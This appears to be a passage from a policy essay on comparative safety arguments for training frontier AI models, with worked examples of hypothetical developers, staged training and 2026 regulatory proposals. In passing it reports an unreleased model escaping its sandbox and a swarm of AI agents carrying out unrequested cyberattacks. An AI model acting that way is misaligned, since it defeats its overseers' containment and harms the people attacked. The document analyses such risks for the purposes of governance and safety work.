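The reply is a better defence of continuing to develop models than of weakening safeguards. A company that stops developing models may lose influence over the technology, but one that keeps its monitoring and access controls usually loses some money and speed. GovAI also notes that a good safety record can attract customers and staff.

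Comparison can also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as current industry-wide ones, and share enough information to make that possible. This would stop a company from using the worst performer as its benchmark, provided that "current" meant a fixed level that would not fall if everyone's safeguards weakened.

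The law may also discourage the practice. GovAI argues that a company that recognised a risk, protected against it and then weakened the protection could not easily claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. It compares this to the case of a worker who inhales asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

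### When extra protection achieves little

The argument that a company wastes effort by restricting capabilities everyone already has is still partly right. If an equally capable model is free to download and has no working safeguards, a determined criminal who knows how to use it will use it. Blocking that criminal's requests on Alder's service may then prevent very little harm, and the filter may also refuse legitimate questions from students and researchers.

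OpenAI used a comparison of this kind when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how gpt-oss was fine-tuned to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

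The comparison with o3 is mostly an argument from inability, because o3 was below the danger level. The comparison with other open models is a true marginal-risk argument, and it showed a possible small increase. Testing the worst case was right for a model whose weights anyone can modify. But the results cover only two kinds of misuse, not accidents or loss of control.

The argument is strongest when the model already available has open weights, because nobody can withdraw the copies. A rival's online service is a less stable baseline. If Birch repairs its safeguards next month, Alder's model, with its weakened safeguards, becomes the easiest one to misuse. If Alder has published the weights by then, it cannot take them back.

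The other model must also be just as useful to the people in question. An open model that matches Alder's on a benchmark but needs a rack of expensive chips does not give an ordinary criminal the same help as a cheap app. Fake sexual images had been possible for decades, but they became a much larger problem when the tools became easy to use.

Where these conditions hold, the money spent on a redundant safeguard may do more good elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues considered it infeasible to stop the spread of image models that already ran on phones and laptops. They saw more promise in restricting models built to make abusive images and in having social media platforms remove the images. A company that wanted to drop a redundant safeguard could be asked to fund such measures instead, and to restore the safeguard for its next model if that model can do something free models cannot.

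## When the applicant is at the frontier

A comparative argument holds that if a planned run stays within the reference model's compute, data and method, the new model should be no more capable than the reference. A developer that aims to surpass every deployed model can't argue this way, because no deployed model provides an upper limit for its run. In this section, the frontier means the highest capability among released models, except where the text says that unreleased ones count too.

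### Why no reference can bound the run

Let $C(m)$ stand for a model's capability in one area of risk, such as hacking. The applicant has to name a deployed and studied model $r$ for which

$$C(\text{planned}) \le C(r).$$

If the developer intends to beat the best deployed model, no choice of $r$ will work. The comparison still gives a lower bound on capability, since the new model can presumably do at least what its predecessors can, but the reviewer needs an upper bound. The developer may also be the first to encounter a sudden jump in some capability, because no earlier training run has reached the same scale.

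Evidence about behaviour doesn't carry over safely either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that an equally misaligned swarm with greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. A flaw that a reviewer could tolerate in the reference model may therefore be unacceptable in a more capable successor, even if the two models behave in the same way.

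The EU's AI Act also compares models with the frontier, but it uses the comparison to impose duties. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it treats a model that has them as posing systemic risk. A follower who proves that its model matches the leader's therefore also proves that the Act's strictest duties apply to it. The EU code may relieve the follower of some of these duties if the leader's model qualifies as a safe reference. A leader has the same duties but can't get this relief, because the code grants it only to models whose benchmark scores are no higher than the reference's.

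A company at the frontier may still be able to use the argument for some risks. Suppose it expects its new model to set records in mathematics and software, but removes dangerous biology from the training data. It could try to show that the model will be no better at biology than an earlier one. This is hard to establish before training, because a model that reasons better and can search the web may make up for what its training data left out.

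### Citing the applicant's own unreleased model

A developer whose planned model would outperform every model on the market may already have a stronger unreleased model. It knows exactly how it trained that model and can test it at any time, so it can document how the two models' inputs compare better than almost any other applicant. It will have more trouble showing that the unreleased model's risk is known and acceptable.

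Internal use sometimes shows a developer that its model isn't safe. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Internal use without incidents is harder to interpret. A company's staff are far fewer than the public and seldom try to misuse the model, so their use reveals little about common accidents or how well the safeguards would withstand attackers. Less evidence is lost about rare catastrophes, since even a year on the market would have provided little.

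Suppose Cedar, another hypothetical company, has an unreleased model, X, that is stronger than anything on sale. It now wants to train a new model, Y, using no more of any input than X did. If outside evaluators have fully assessed X and found its risk acceptable, Cedar can reasonably reuse that assessment by comparing Y with X. Without a full assessment of X, the comparison doesn't help. Cedar would also have needed a different argument to justify training X.

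Even then, the comparison covers only the uses that the evaluators considered. If X runs on Cedar's own computers under close monitoring, the assessment of X may support using Y in the same way. It can't support selling Y, because the public does not have X. The marginal risk of releasing Y comes from giving everyone capabilities that only Cedar's staff had before.

Developers may soon have more reason to use an unreleased model as the reference. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, which could widen the gap between its best internal and public models. Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will cover at least any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A published assessment of that kind, preferably with outside review, is about the least a reviewer should accept for an unreleased reference model.

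### Citing a rival's model

If Birch has released a model stronger than the one Cedar plans, Cedar is not at the frontier and could in principle argue that its model will not exceed Birch's. But Cedar can't inspect Birch's training records. Suppose outsiders estimate that Birch's model used two to six times the effective compute of Cedar's last model, and Cedar plans a run at three times. The run may well use no more than Birch's did, but a cautious reviewer has to assume Birch used only two times and reject the argument.

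Cedar could avoid guessing at Birch's inputs by testing Birch's model through the public service and forecasting its own model's scores from its own earlier runs. If Birch's safeguards hide some of the model's abilities, Cedar will set its ceiling too low, which is inconvenient but safe. The more serious problem is that Cedar can't tell whether the risk of Birch's model is acceptable, because it doesn't know how often attackers get past the safeguards or what Birch's staff have seen go wrong.

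Outside evaluators might be able to help. Amodei wants every frontier company to give a team of evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training processes. An organisation with teams at both Birch and Cedar could tell a reviewer whether Cedar's plan fell within Birch's inputs, without revealing either company's methods to the other. But both companies would have to agree to this use of their secrets, and Birch would have little reason to help a competitor.

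### Calling the run a small step

An applicant might admit that the new model will be better than the reference, but only slightly. This gives up the claim that the model will not exceed the reference, and it invites the drift that comes from approving one small increase after another.

A small step can still be safe, but that depends on how far the last model was from the developer's red line. Suppose the red line is a score of 50 percent on a hacking test, and each doubling of effective compute has so far added 4 points. The developer plans a run with 30 percent more effective compute than its last model, which should add about 1.5 points ($4 \times \log_2 1.3$). If the last model scored 20 percent, the gain could be ten times the forecast and the new model would still be well below the line. If it scored 48 percent, the same step should bring the new model to 49.5 percent, and a forecast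 error of one point could put it over.

The run is safe if the planned model will stay far below the red line, but its safety is doubtful if the model will come close. An applicant who relies on that distance is making an inability argument, which claims that the model won't be capable of causing the harm. The applicant should therefore state the red line and defend the forecast that the model will stay well below it.

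### Three applicants

Suppose a reviewer's reference model has an effective compute of $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and scores 40 percent on a hacking test, where the red line is 50 percent. Outside evaluators have fully assessed the model and found its risk acceptable, and every applicant can see the records it needs. In past runs, each tripling of effective compute added about 12 points to the score. Three companies apply on the same day.

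**Alder** plans to use 30 percent of the reference's effective compute, with the same training method, the same kinds of data and equal safeguards. The trend predicts a score of about 27 percent. If Alder's method were three times as efficient as it thinks, the run would be at 90 percent of the reference's effective compute, but at four times it would be at 120 percent, so the reviewer should check that Alder has changed nothing important. Alder may rely on comparison, but it still has to test the finished model and account for accidents and loss of control, which an additional model can make more likely even if it is no more capable.

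Birch plans to pre-train a model with 60 percent of the reference model's effective compute, then apply a new form of reinforcement learning. The comparison covers the base model, because everything up to that point resembles the reference, but not the new method. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero far stronger than its base model with little extra compute, so Birch can't treat the method as a minor change.

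Birch could train in stages, applying the new method a little at a time and testing the model after each stage. The reviewer sets a ceiling of 37 percent, three points below the reference, and allows another stage only if a gain twice the largest so far would leave the model at or below it. She uses experiments on small models to decide whether the first stage may begin.

| Point in training | Score | Largest gain so far | Score if the next stage gains twice that | Decision |
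|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | None yet | Not available | Start, if tests on small models support it |
| After stage 1 | 24% | 4 points | 32% | Continue |
| After stage 2 | 29% | 5 points | 39% | Pause |

After the pause, Birch can keep the model as it is, ask for shorter stages, or make a different argument. If its forecasts are good, Birch might show that the finished model will stay well below the 50 percent red line whether or not it exceeds the reference. If the finished model is no more capable than the reference, Birch can measure and compare the two, which it could not do before training.

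Cedar plans to use the same method as the reference with three times the effective compute, so the comparison fails for the run as a whole, but it may hold for the beginning. Until Cedar has used about a third of its planned compute, it has used no more than the reference did, and a partly trained large model is usually weaker than a smaller one that has finished training on the same compute. The reviewer could therefore let Cedar start, provided Cedar has agreed what happens after that first third.

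The trend predicts a final score of 52 percent. If past forecasts have been wrong by up to 8 points, the true figure could be anywhere from 44 to 60. Cedar therefore can't show that the model will stay below a red line of 50 percent, though it could if the red line were at 70. It must instead show that its safeguards would be adequate for a model that scores 60 percent. These safeguards have to include security and controls on internal use, because someone could steal the model during training and Cedar's staff could use it the day training ends.

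Cedar could also pause for tests each time effective compute grows by 25 percent. Five such steps would take it from the reference to about three times the reference ($1.25^5 \approx 3.05$), and each should add about 2.4 points. The model should score about 47 percent after the third step and almost reach the red line after the fourth. Cedar would need the stronger safeguards in place before the fourth step, or it would have to stop after the third. These tests should include some post-training.

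| Applicant | May rely on comparison for | Must otherwise show |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: 30% of the reference, same method | The whole run | That the finished model matches the forecast |
| Birch: within the reference on compute, new method | Pre-training only | Inability, adequate safeguards, or a staged run that stops below the ceiling |
| Cedar: three times the reference | At most the first third of the run | Adequate safeguards, with tests and stopping points; inability only if the red line is far away |

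Staged training limits how far capability can rise between one test and the next, so a developer can stop before building a model it isn't ready for. It does not prove that the final model will be safe, and it only works if the tests are good and the developer is willing to stop.

OpenAI has been in a position like Cedar's. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, the higher of the company's two danger levels. OpenAI could no longer safely rely on an argument from inability, so it turned to safeguards and worked on securing its research environments, monitoring the models' written reasoning and improving alignment.

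In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The word "continuing" suggests checks partway through, much like Cedar's. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. For the same reason, an applicant at the frontier can't rely on comparison with systems already deployed.

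Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. It expects this argument to change as models improve. When the risk first becomes plausible, the argument may be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers would need to restrict the models' access, monitor their behaviour, and provide evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

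### Anthropic's commitment for when it leads

Anthropic's policy contains a specific promise for a developer that is ahead of everyone else. It applies if two conditions are met:

- Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model.
- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.

Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. This commitment ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

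A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows 9-fold, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold.

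The policy also outlines what the strong argument should establish. The models should not make any group, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether the group uses Anthropic's products or steals the weights. They should not significantly help malicious insiders, including the chief executive, to cause one, and they should be unlikely to cause one on their own. These are the right things for a leading developer to show, because they depend on Anthropic's own models and safeguards.

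The promise has serious limits. Anthropic warns that in many cases it will not have enough information to determine whether the scenario applies. Leads in this industry are also short. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the US companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The policy doesn't define "soon", but a rival three months behind would probably meet any reasonable definition. Anthropic could then be the first to build a highly capable model without this commitment applying.

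The lead also limits how long a delay could last. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, considers anything over two months a significant lead, and stops while its rivals continue at their previous speed. After four months, its lead has shrunk to two months and the promise lapses, whether or not the argument is ready.

Anthropic makes a separate commitment for a close race. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary. This commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors is careless. Neither commitment would require Anthropic to wait if a reckless rival were close behind, although it has said it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Yet a close race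 with a reckless rival may well be the most dangerous of these situations.

GovAI calls the bar for "highly capable" very high. Its researchers first reacted rather negatively to the rewritten policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to pause. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company took those risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. But the researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and an escape clause had made the old commitment conditional. They came to see the new policy more positively because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

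GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else. It suggests, for example, requiring the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. That would suit a leading developer well, because it would apply in a close race and cause little delay.

### Whether the 2026 proposals distinguish leaders from followers

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to Parekh, the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A company well behind would not have to make a comparative argument, but one close behind would probably face the same rules as the leader.

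Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would have to complete a risk assessment every time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a release, internal use or the training itself if the risk to the public was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process. Comparative arguments are designed for a similar review before training, but Amodei would require this review only of frontier developers, who are the least able to use such arguments.

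Under the speed limit Amodei proposes, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier, during which it can still use them for safety and security research. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A model that stays behind the frontier would not trigger such a rule. The frontier for such a rule should include unreleased models, because a company can use an internal model to build the next one without releasing it.

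Amodei had earlier considered slowing the whole frontier by limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. In the second part of the article, Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without safety and security to match. These thresholds would apply equally to a leader and a follower once each reached them, so the follower would need its own safeguards, though it could learn from the leader's.

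OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's precautions by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in closed environments. During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale. This division helps in judging unreleased reference models because it makes clear that a model safe enough for research may not be safe enough for release.

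Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise only as developers proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. Limits like these would restrict the leading developer first, and others only when they caught up.

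The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's December article "The strongest AI bills yet". Such limits would mainly constrain developers trying to go beyond existing models. They could also constrain a follower if growth were measured from the company's own previous model, because a company that jumped from a weak model to the leader's level would have grown very fast without advancing the frontier.

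International proposals are less developed. In the last step of Amodei's September plan, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, and that regulators try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. If countries ever agreed to hold capability at its current level, every developer would have to show that its next run stayed within the limit, so comparison with existing systems would become the main test of compliance. Verification would then have to cover training methods and data as well as chips.

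### Who pays for the proof

When reviewers accept comparisons, the leader pays for most of the evidence. Suppose a full assessment costs $20 million and a comparison costs $2 million. If one leader and five followers each train a similar model, the total is $30 million instead of $120 million, but the leader pays two-thirds of it and its competitors get most of the benefit. The leader also has a reason to keep its records secret, so that followers can't use its model as a reference. A regulator could charge followers a share of the original cost in return for access to the assessment.

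Time may matter more than money. Amodei describes the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model as "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). For a company three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead. Amodei would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

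Meanwhile, followers need less compute to catch up as time passes. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer can match a model after six months with about 58 percent of the original compute, and after a year with a third. Amodei's figures for the gaps between companies and countries are one participant's estimate, not a measurement, but if they are right, a follower may be able to copy a leader's capability before anyone has had much time to study the leader's model.

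A release also changes what other developers may build, because once a model qualifies as a reference, they can all train up to its level with a lighter review. Suppose Cedar's new model adds 0.02 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and ten other developers then build equally capable models that add 0.01 points each. The total increase is 0.12 points, six times the increase Cedar assessed. Before a reviewer accepts a frontier model as a future reference, she should ask whether the risk would still be acceptable if ten companies had one like it. She could also approve the model for release without allowing anyone to cite it as a reference.

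Amodei acknowledges part of this problem. He thinks a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices more strongly, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race to the front leads others to race towards superintelligence too, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can also set a good example from second place. Second place is also attractive under a comparative scheme because the company there has a reference model, which the leader lacks.

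The leader's rivals may suspect its motives whatever it proposes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown can protect a leader's position. Comparative review alone protects it less, because it slows the leader and lets followers catch up. But it also makes overtaking harder, because a follower that plans to surpass the leader can't use the easy route.

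It also favors developers who copy existing methods. Birch, with its new training method, faces a harder review than Alder, which copied an old one. That is reasonable if the new method might make the model more capable, but a developer would face the same harder review if its new method was meant to make its model easier to monitor or less likely to deceive. A reviewer could reduce this burden by offering such developers quick staged approval, with tests at each stage to confirm that the change had not raised capability.
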